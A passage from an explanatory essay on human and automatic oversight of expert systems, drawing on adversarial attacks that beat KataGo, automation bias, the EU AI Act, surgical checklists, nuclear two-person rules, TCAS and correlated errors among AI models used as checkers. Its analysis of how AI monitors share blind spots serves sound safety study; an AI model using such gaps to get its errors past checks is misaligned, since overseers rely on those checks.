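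That result came when people still knew things about chess that computers didn't. Engines have improved enormously since then, and it would now be risky to assume that a person correcting an engine's move improves it. Correspondence chess, which allows engines and gives players days to think, still has human champions, but nearly all games at the top end in draws. If both sides can already avoid losing, any skill the person adds barely shows in the results.

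People may contribute more where a program has a known weakness. A novice beat the program that was beating KataGo with the ring attack, so someone who knew about the attack could warn KataGo to save a threatened ring, even if they were a far weaker player overall. But the same person would ruin KataGo's play if they corrected every move that looked odd, since many of its best moves look odd to novices.

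Even advice from a fairly good source can do harm if a learner uses it badly. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) compared ways for programs to consult an existing controller, or "expert", such as a hand-designed way of walking for a robot. When the expert was about as good as the program could become alone, one method did worse than learning without an expert. The expert in these tests was software, but a person's advice could cause the same problem.

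### Deferring to the machine

Outside games, people working with an AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately, according to *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were clearest in tasks that involved choosing between options, which is what an overseer does.

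Most of these experiments used AI systems weaker than those of 2026. Stronger systems might explain their decisions better, but they will also outperform people on more tasks, which is where the combinations did worse. An average over many experiments is also a poor guide to rare disasters, where catching one error could outweigh hundreds of slightly worse decisions.

People can also make mistakes by relying too much on a machine's output, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

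| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion. The study was small, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers. Still, a reviewer who sees the machine's answer before forming an opinion is a much less independent check. Asking for the person's judgment first would help, although it takes longer and is impossible if the person can't do the task.

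A program's good record makes people a weaker safeguard. Someone who has seen it make 10,000 sound decisions has good reason to trust the next one, so they are less likely to question it on the rare occasion when it is disastrous.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which include certain systems used in hiring, in border control and as parts of medical devices. The text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

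- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The Article requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A stop button also helps only if the system can stop safely, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

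The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control or asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Separate confirmation should help, but both people could still defer to the machine's match if they see it first.

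These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

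Go programs wouldn't have to comply because they aren't high-risk, and AI-flown fighters wouldn't because the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

It is also unclear how to prove that a company has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. A company could teach its staff about automation bias without making them any better at spotting errors. A more direct test would be to insert known errors into their work and count how many they catch, but Article 14 sets no pass mark.

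## How high-consequence work checks its own experts

Surgeons, pilots, nurses and nuclear weapons crews all work under checks they can't skip just because they are good at their jobs. Researchers have studied some of these checks for decades, and the results are mixed.

### Why experts don't learn by trial and error

KataGo could lose millions of games while it learned because the losses did no harm. A surgeon's mistakes harm patients, and a surgeon who performs 200 operations a year for 30 years has only 6,000 to learn from.

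A surgeon's results are also a poor guide to their skill. Suppose one surgeon loses 1% of patients and another, with similar patients, loses 2%. Over 100 operations, the better surgeon has a 26% chance of two or more deaths, and the worse one has a 40% chance of at most one death. A hospital that judged them by a year's results could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Professions therefore move trial and error to settings where mistakes do less harm. Pilots practise engine failures in simulators, and trainee surgeons operate beside a senior surgeon who can take over. In real work, people are judged on whether they followed the procedure as well as on the outcome, so a safe landing doesn't excuse a crew that broke a landing rule. Procedures also let people learn from accidents elsewhere, because a crash in one country can change the rules for pilots everywhere.

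A procedure can be wrong for an unusual case, as KataGo's passing rule was in a seki, so professions usually allow exceptions. The World Health Organization's manual for surgical teams (WHO, 2009) calls for a working pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, before anyone gives an anaesthetic. A team may go ahead without one to save a life or limb if its members agree.

### Judging a decision by its result

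People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described decisions to students and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain from a heart condition. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate.

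Students rated a doctor's decision to operate higher when they read that the operation had succeeded than when they read that the patient had died. They knew they had all the information the doctor had, and those Baron and Hershey asked said that results shouldn't affect their ratings.

Experts can judge the same care more harshly when the patient's injury is worse. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of anaesthetists who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

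If a reviewer doesn't know what the doctor knew, a death is some evidence that the doctor missed something. But Baron and Hershey's students did know what the doctor knew, so the outcome gave them no such evidence.

AlphaZero is also trained to evaluate the positions in a game by the game's result. Averaging over millions of games removes much of the error this causes, but a hospital reviewing a single death can't average over many cases.

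### The surgical safety checklist

The WHO launched a 19-item surgical checklist in 2008. Teams go through it aloud at three points in an operation: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They confirm the patient's identity and where the surgeon will cut, ask about allergies and expected blood loss, and check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the end, a nurse confirms that all sponges and needles are accounted for.

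The check happens at fixed points, so nobody has to notice a danger to trigger it. One person, often a nurse, coordinates it. WHO advises that this person "can and should" stop the team from moving on until each step is satisfactory, but warns that doing so may irritate colleagues.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, Tanzania. They reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* that deaths and serious complications fell sharply. Many countries adopted the checklist, and Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before each Ontario hospital adopted it with three months after. They found almost no change in deaths or complications, as they reported in *Introduction of Surgical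 Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues then reported a large fall in complications at two Norwegian hospitals in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*.

| Study | Operations | Deaths, before and after | Complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight countries | 7,688 | 1.5% and 0.8% | 11.0% and 7.0% |
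| 101 Ontario hospitals | 215,711 | 0.71% and 0.65% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Two Norwegian hospitals | 4,475 | 1.6% and 1.0% | 19.9% and 11.5% |

The fall in deaths in Norway could easily have been chance, and so could the one in Ontario.

The eight-hospital study compared the same operating rooms before and after the checklist was introduced, with no control group, and the staff knew that researchers were studying them. The improvement may have had different causes at different hospitals. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96% and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which looks like the checklist working as intended. Another hospital already carried out all six measured safety steps for 94% of patients, and this figure didn't change. Its complication rate still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, so something else was responsible, perhaps better teamwork,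 closer attention during the study or luck.

The Ontario study was large enough to rule out a benefit as big as the one Haynes and colleagues found, but not a smaller one. Its results are consistent with anything from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% increase. Ontario's patients also had less to gain, because 61% of the operations were day surgery, after which few patients die. Even so, if the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it would mean about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

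Ontario hospitals may also not have used the checklist properly. They reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody required them to train their teams first. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape, a Harvard patient-safety expert, doubted those figures in an editorial. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues discuss, teams completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. Patients whose teams completed it had far lower odds of death than patients before the change, but the rest had no better odds. Teams probably skip the checklist more often when a patient is in urgent danger, though, which would make it look more effective than it is.

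The Norwegian trial deals with part of this problem by introducing the checklist in five surgical specialties one after another, in random order. Complications fell by 8.4 percentage points, to 11.5%, in operations where teams used all three parts of the checklist. Across all operations after its introduction, they fell by 7.5 points, which is still a big improvement. However, five specialties are a small number to randomise, and the doctors who recorded the complications could have known whether their department was using the checklist.

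González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three analyses that pool many checklist studies. All three found fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in them as "critically low" because of flaws in their methods, including how they combined results and dealt with publication bias. Most of the underlying studies were also observational. The checklist probably helps when a team stops and talks through it, but Ontario's experience suggests that ordering every hospital to use it achieves much less.

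### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The type of medicine or patient triggers the check, and the second nurse can hold up the dose by disagreeing. For the checks to be independent, each nurse must examine the prescription, calculation and syringe without telling the other what to expect.

In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses did a second check for over 90% of these doses, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the rest, one nurse shared information that could influence the other's answer.

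These checks made no detectable difference. Observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. An error was any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. Each check took the second nurse about six minutes, and the checks cost the hospital around A\$2.7 million a year.

The same hospital left double-checking optional for lower-risk medicines. Nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of those doses. The double-checked doses had an error rate of 29 per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. Nurses who asked for help because they were unsure may have paid more attention to the answer. But the observers didn't assign the checks at random, so the two groups of doses may have differed in other ways.

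Independent checks were too rare in Sydney to show whether they work. Douglass and colleagues (2018) tested double-checking more directly by planting errors in a simulated emergency. When two nurses checked, 33% of pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9% when one nurse checked. Every pair that double-checked noticed that a vial contained the wrong medicine, compared with about half of the pairs that used a single check. The study had only 43 pairs, but it suggests that a second check can help, though most pairs that double-checked still missed the wrong dose.

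Other simulations are less encouraging. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses had discussed the wrong step and accepted it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise with planted hazards, staff completed a median of one of the seven double-check items.

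A hospital's records wouldn't reveal any of this. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a completed form doesn't prove two people checked independently.

### The two-person rule

The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, and either can stop the work. The rule applies even when nobody is under suspicion.

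Launching a Minuteman missile also takes more than one person. Two officers in an underground control centre must turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second control centre must also send a launch command.

The rule guards against theft, sabotage and unauthorised launches, but not against unwise orders. A US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, and the officers' job is to confirm that the order is genuine.

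Nobody can run a trial of this rule. No one has ever launched a US nuclear missile without authority, but that might be true even if the rule did very little. A whole series of checks can also lapse, as in 2007, when airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. Several people were supposed to verify what the missiles carried, and they didn't. For about 36 hours, nobody realised that the warheads had left their storage site.

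The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can make nuclear sites less secure. He gives three reasons:

- Any new guard might be the one who helps a thief.
- Guards may work less hard when they expect others to catch whatever they miss.
- Managers who feel safer may take more risks, such as moving weapons more often.

Sagan shows how this could happen but not how often it does. His first reason applies to some checks much more than others. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help a thief, and any guard could do so alone. With 10 guards, there is about a 1% chance that at least one is disloyal, and with 100 guards it is about 10%. But if a theft needs two particular guards to cooperate, and their loyalties are unrelated, the chance is one in a million. Adding people who could each do harm alone therefore raises the risk, while the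 two-person rule lowers it by requiring agreement.

But two people's loyalties can be related. In 1984 two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her, an attack that Matthew Bunn and Sagan discuss in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). Sagan's point about effort also applies to pairs, because two officers who each trust the other to read the label may be no better than one. Something similar happened with the nurses in Sydney.

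### Abandoning a bad landing approach

An airliner's approach is stable when it is on the right path, at the right speed and descent rate, with its wheels and flaps set for landing. Airlines typically require this by 1,000 feet above the airport in cloud and 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is unstable at or below that height, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again. At many airlines, either pilot can call for a go-around.

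Crews rarely follow the rule to abandon an unstable approach, even though the trigger is precise, the fallback is familiar, and both pilots can see the instruments. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, found that about 3% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews abandon only about 3% of those. In a million flights, that would mean about 35,000 unstable approaches and about 1,000 go-arounds.

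Nearly all unstable approaches that pilots continue end in a safe landing, which probably explains much of why pilots break the rule to abandon them. Suppose an unstable approach caused an accident once in 10,000 times. A pilot who landed from one every month would expect to wait over 800 years for an accident. Each safe landing would make the rule look unnecessary, so experience teaches pilots to drop a habit that protects them, much as a rare disaster barely affects an AI system trained on results.

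The pilots may be right about some approaches. An aircraft that is slightly fast at 1,000 feet often stabilizes well before the runway, and going around has its own risks. Blajev and Curtis report that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous result, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits. They recommended separating the height at which an approach should be stable from a lower height at which the crew must abandon an unstable approach. A rule that stops fewer harmless landings may be easier to enforce.

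The right to call for a go-around can also be useless if the other pilot ignores the call. In May 2010 an Air India Express jet approached Mangalore too high and too fast. The first officer called for a go-around three times, but the captain continued, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing 158 people.

### A machine that takes over from the pilot

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of their height or pass out in a hard turn. Warnings don't help an unconscious pilot, so engineers from Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force built the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which can take control of an F-16. It entered service in 2014.

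An automatic ground collision avoidance system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the recovery would only just clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5g and then returns control to the pilot. A conscious pilot can override it.

The designers decided that the system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent collisions. It therefore waits until an alert pilot would almost certainly have reacted. This leaves less margin for error, but pilots who have to fly low would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

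In 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona during a hard turn, and the jet dived towards the ground at supersonic speed. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system pulled it up, and the student recovered. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. The evidence is unusually strong for a safeguard, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground would almost certainly have died without it. But the system depends on an accurate map and position, and it doesn't detect other aircraft.

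### When the warning and the controller disagree

Airliners carry a separate system, TCAS, to prevent mid-air collisions. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates the time until they are closest. If that time falls below a threshold, usually between 15 and 35 seconds, it tells the crews what to do. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". In most airliners, the pilots must then fly the manoeuvre themselves.

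On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a DHL cargo Boeing carrying two were on course to collide at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A single air traffic controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the display that would normally have warned him.

According to the German accident investigators' 2004 report, the controller noticed the danger about 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew heard both instructions and followed the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS instructions. Both aircraft descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing everyone on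 board.

Either safeguard alone could have prevented the collision. The planes would have flown apart if both crews had followed TCAS. Without TCAS, if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The disaster came from combining the two safeguards without a clear rule about which had priority. Investigators found that the international rules and the Tupolev crew's manuals were ambiguous on this point.

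In January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets came within a few hundred feet of each other after one crew obeyed a mistaken controller instead of TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system. A violent manoeuvre to avoid the collision injured about 100 people. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller tells them the opposite. Engineers also improved the software's ability to reverse its advice when one crew doesn't comply.

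Giving TCAS priority makes sense because it measures the other aircraft directly, updates every second and coordinates with the other crew. A controller working from radar has older information and may not know that TCAS has acted. Pilots still provide a human check because they can refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, such as a descent into a mountain.

### Planted images in baggage screening

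Weapons almost never appear in the X-ray images that airport security staff search, which makes the staff more likely to miss one. Many airports therefore use software that adds a fake gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software reveals that it was fake; otherwise, it shows what they missed.

The planted images make targets less rare, give screeners immediate feedback, and let supervisors measure performance. A screener who catches 80 of 100 planted images has an estimated detection rate of 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points. A supervisor could learn almost nothing from the same person's record with real bombs, because the screener will probably never see one.

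Laboratory evidence supports the idea. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback. That practice differs somewhat from adding occasional fakes to ordinary work, and the participants were laboratory volunteers, not professional screeners.

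Planted images also test only the threats in the software's library and only the screener's eyesight. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons and explosives through US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they don't show that planted images failed, only that a good score on one part of a check may be weak evidence about the whole. Undercover tests are slower and more expensive but come closer to what an attacker would do.

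### Letting AI decide how many people check

In many European countries, two radiologists read every breast-screening scan. This takes a lot of skilled labour, though the vast majority of scans show no cancer. A Swedish trial tested whether AI could identify which scans needed a second reader.

About 106,000 women took part. For half of them, two radiologists read each scan without AI. For the other half, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans, but radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

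Gommers and colleagues published the full trial results in *Interval Cancer, Sensitivity, and Specificity Comparing AI-Supported Mammography Screening with Standard Double Reading* (The Lancet, January 2026). Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that using AI cut the number of readings by 44%.

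The most important measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew too quickly to be visible at the screening. The AI group had 12% fewer, at about 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. A difference that small could be due to chance, but the new method was not noticeably worse, which is what the trial was designed to test.

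This is better evidence than most professional checks have, because the researchers assigned women at random and waited about two years to count the cancers that screening hadn't caught. The arrangement also differs from having a person approve a machine's decision, because a radiologist read every scan and the AI directed the extra attention to those most likely to need it.

The method is weakest when the AI gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, because only one radiologist will read the scan and may trust the score. The interval cancers include any harm from this, so it can't have been common enough in the trial to outweigh the benefits. But the trial used one AI system in one country, with radiologists who were used to reading scans in pairs. A hospital with a different system, or with staff who had spent years relying on the scores, would need to count its own missed cancers.

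## How machine safeguards and human checks compare

A nurse who double-checks a dose and a shield that blocks a robot's move both examine an action that someone or something else has chosen, and can stop it before it does harm. Below, "player" means whoever or whatever chooses the actions, such as a surgeon, a pilot or a Go program.

| | Human check | Automatic safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weaker if the checker hears the answer first or learned from the same teachers | Weaker if it shares training data, sensors or designers with the player |
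| Speed | Seconds to minutes | Usually a fraction of a second |
| Authority to stop | Depends on rank and confidence | Immediate, unless someone switches it off |
| Wear | People tire and stop expecting problems | It doesn't tire, but its assumptions go out of date |
| Learning from near misses | One explanation may be enough | Needs many examples or a new rule, but every copy gets the update |
| Who answers for the result | The checker can | Only the people who built or operate it can |

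Independence matters most, because a check that fails whenever the player fails is useless, however fast or tireless it is.

### What a second check is worth

Suppose a player makes a harmful error in one action in 100, and a check misses one harmful error in 100. If the two fail independently, one action in 10,000 does harm. If the check instead misses half of the player's errors, the rate is one in 200. In general,

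$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{player errs}) \times P(\text{check misses} \mid \text{player errs})$$

The last term is the check's miss rate on this player's errors, which can be much higher than its miss rate on errors in general. A check might catch 99% of the errors testers plant and still miss half of those the player makes.

A check is much less effective if it shares even a small blind spot with the player. Suppose the check always misses a fraction $s$ of the player's errors because of the shared blind spot, and misses a fraction $m$ of the rest. Overall, it misses $s + (1-s)m$ of the errors. If $s$ is 10% and $m$ is 1%, it misses 10.9%, so a player that errs in 1% of its actions does harm about once in 920 actions. Even if the check caught every error outside the blind spot, the player would still do harm once in 1,000 actions.

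A check that misses 10% of all errors but shares no blind spots with the player also achieves one in 1,000, even though it is ten times as careless.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. To check that two programs fail together no more than once in a billion hours, testers would have to run them for billions of hours.

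### Programs written separately that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. If the teams make different mistakes, the vote removes nearly all of them.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs make different mistakes. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, working separately from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly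 tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed together, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two of those tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, so people who never speak to each other can still find the same things difficult.

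Proponents of N-version programming, led by Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, objected that the students had worked too casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those from the critics' own experiments with published failure rates. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a method close to the one the critics recommended and still found that failures weren't independent.

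Voting still greatly reduced failures in the 1986 experiment. On average, a single program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, while a group of three that took a majority vote failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on about 1. Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts. They had tested versions of one small program and said the result might not extend to others.

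### How often AI models make the same mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the roughly 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

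Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that ever failed, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs, including many pairs from different coding tools. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

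Majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, but much of the gain came from outvoting one program that had failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single-program average would have been about 173.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when all five came from the same model. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This is a weakness in a safeguard, which has to work in rare and extreme situations.

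Models also tend to make the same mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a rate of 87% for legal questions.

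Suppose a second model checks the first by answering the same questions and objecting when its answer differs. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer 60% of those times, it will approve 30% of the first model's errors. Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used AI models as judges. The judges gave weaker models too much credit by accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

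It isn't clear whether the problem gets worse as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had failures more distinct from those of other models. But Kim and colleagues mostly counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, while Nogueira and colleagues counted programs that failed the same tests, and tested only twelve models.

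Choosing dissimilar models reduces shared errors somewhat. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used patterns in the writing of 38 models to estimate how different the models were. They measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the most different scored 0.086. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

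People share fewer errors with each other than AI models do, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three AI models correlated at about 0.77 across 568 questions, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If $r$ is the correlation and all forecasters are equally accurate, averaging three forecasts leaves $(1+2r)/3$ of the error variance of a single forecast. That is 85% for $r = 0.77$ and 47% for $r = 0.2$, so the second and third AI forecasts add little.

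Two people can also stay independent by keeping their answers from each other, though the nurses in Sydney rarely did this. Separation works less well for two AI models, because they may have learned the same mistake from the same data. The 1986 students show that it doesn't always work for people either.

### A weak player who can see the ring

Go offers a clear example of why a check should work differently from the system it checks. A second self-taught program would share KataGo's blind spot for rings. Having KataGo check its own move by thinking longer also has limits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a test on five games that KataGo had lost to a ring attack while using a million visits per move. Given a billion visits at the last position in each game where it could still have won, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

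An amateur who would lose every normal game to KataGo can see that the ring is in danger. The attacker played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

This supports using a weaker checker that makes different mistakes, but not letting it choose KataGo's moves. An amateur can point out a ring of stones in danger and leave KataGo to choose the best move that saves it. If the ring was already safe, KataGo has wasted only one move.

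Even in this role, a person has to know what to look for. Before a specially trained attacker revealed the weakness, an amateur reviewing KataGo's games would have had no reason to watch for rings.

The different checker can also be a machine. An exact Go solver or a shield works from the rules or a model of the environment, so it doesn't inherit mistakes from the policy's training games. But it may share another source of error with the policy, such as a faulty sensor. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate for safety.

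### Speed

An automatic safeguard can usually check an action before the next one is due, but a person often can't. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge an action and the system acts once a second, either the system runs 30 times slower or 29 more actions go ahead during each review.

People can still contribute their judgment in advance by setting limits. Manheim and Homewood give the example of automatic flight systems, which pilots may use only within specified limits on altitude, speed and weather. Hospitals set similar limits on the dose and flow rate of infusion pumps. The people who set these limits have time to think, and the machine then applies their decision at its own speed, but they have to foresee the danger.

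Surgical teams avoid the problem by planning pauses for the checklist. Developers can build similar pauses into an AI system that sends emails or changes software, where a delay of a few minutes seldom matters, but there is no time to pause when an aircraft is about to hit the ground.

### Authority to stop

People with the formal right to stop an expert can't always do so in practice. At Mangalore, the captain ignored the calls for a go-around. An automatic block doesn't depend on anyone's courage to intervene or on the player's agreement.

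This is an advantage only when the block is right. KataGo's passing rule allowed no exceptions, even in a seki, whereas a surgical team can agree to go ahead without an oximeter in an emergency. Designers could let a named person lift an automatic block, but people might then lift it too often, just as pilots too often continue unstable approaches. An automatic safeguard therefore needs a record of who lifted each block and why, and someone to read it.

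### Fatigue and changed conditions

People get tired, and they stop expecting problems when nearly every alarm is false. A program applies the same test to the millionth action as to the first. But the AI and its surroundings change, so the safeguard may no longer suit them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* shows how much a player's weaknesses can change during training. An attack that worked against the latest KataGo also worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not against a much earlier one. An attack that beat that early version worked poorly against the other two. So even if a check caught 99% of the errors made by last month's version of a system, nobody knows how many of this month's it will catch. The problem is most serious for systems that companies retrain often, such as Cursor's coding agent.

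A supervisor can often see that a human checker is tired and send them home, but an outdated safeguard looks the same as a current one. Planted errors, like the fake weapons used in baggage screening, can test both human checkers and automatic safeguards. The errors used to test an automatic safeguard should come from the current version of the game-playing AI.

### Learning from near misses

People and machines can both learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. A pilot who lands safely from an unstable approach becomes more confident about continuing the next one. AlphaZero's training has the same weakness, because a blunder that the opponent misses still counts as part of a win.

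Some professions ask people to report near misses, so that others can judge an action without relying on how it turned out. Developers can do the same for an AI system by logging every action that a safeguard blocks. They would then need to work out which of those actions would have done harm, perhaps by replaying them in a simulator.

People learn from far fewer examples than machines do. Tseng and colleagues note that a person can easily tell a novice how to defend against ring attacks. KataGo practised on many examples and still lost to slightly different rings. However, an update, good or bad, can reach every copy of a program in a day, while an airline has to retrain its pilots in groups.

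### Who answers for the result

A surgeon or pilot who ignores a check can lose their licence, but a program can't be penalised in this way. Responsibility for an automatic safeguard therefore has to fall on people, such as the engineer who set the threshold or the manager who turned the safeguard off. Manheim and Homewood point out that the law sometimes requires an accountable person, and that good oversight doesn't by itself provide one.

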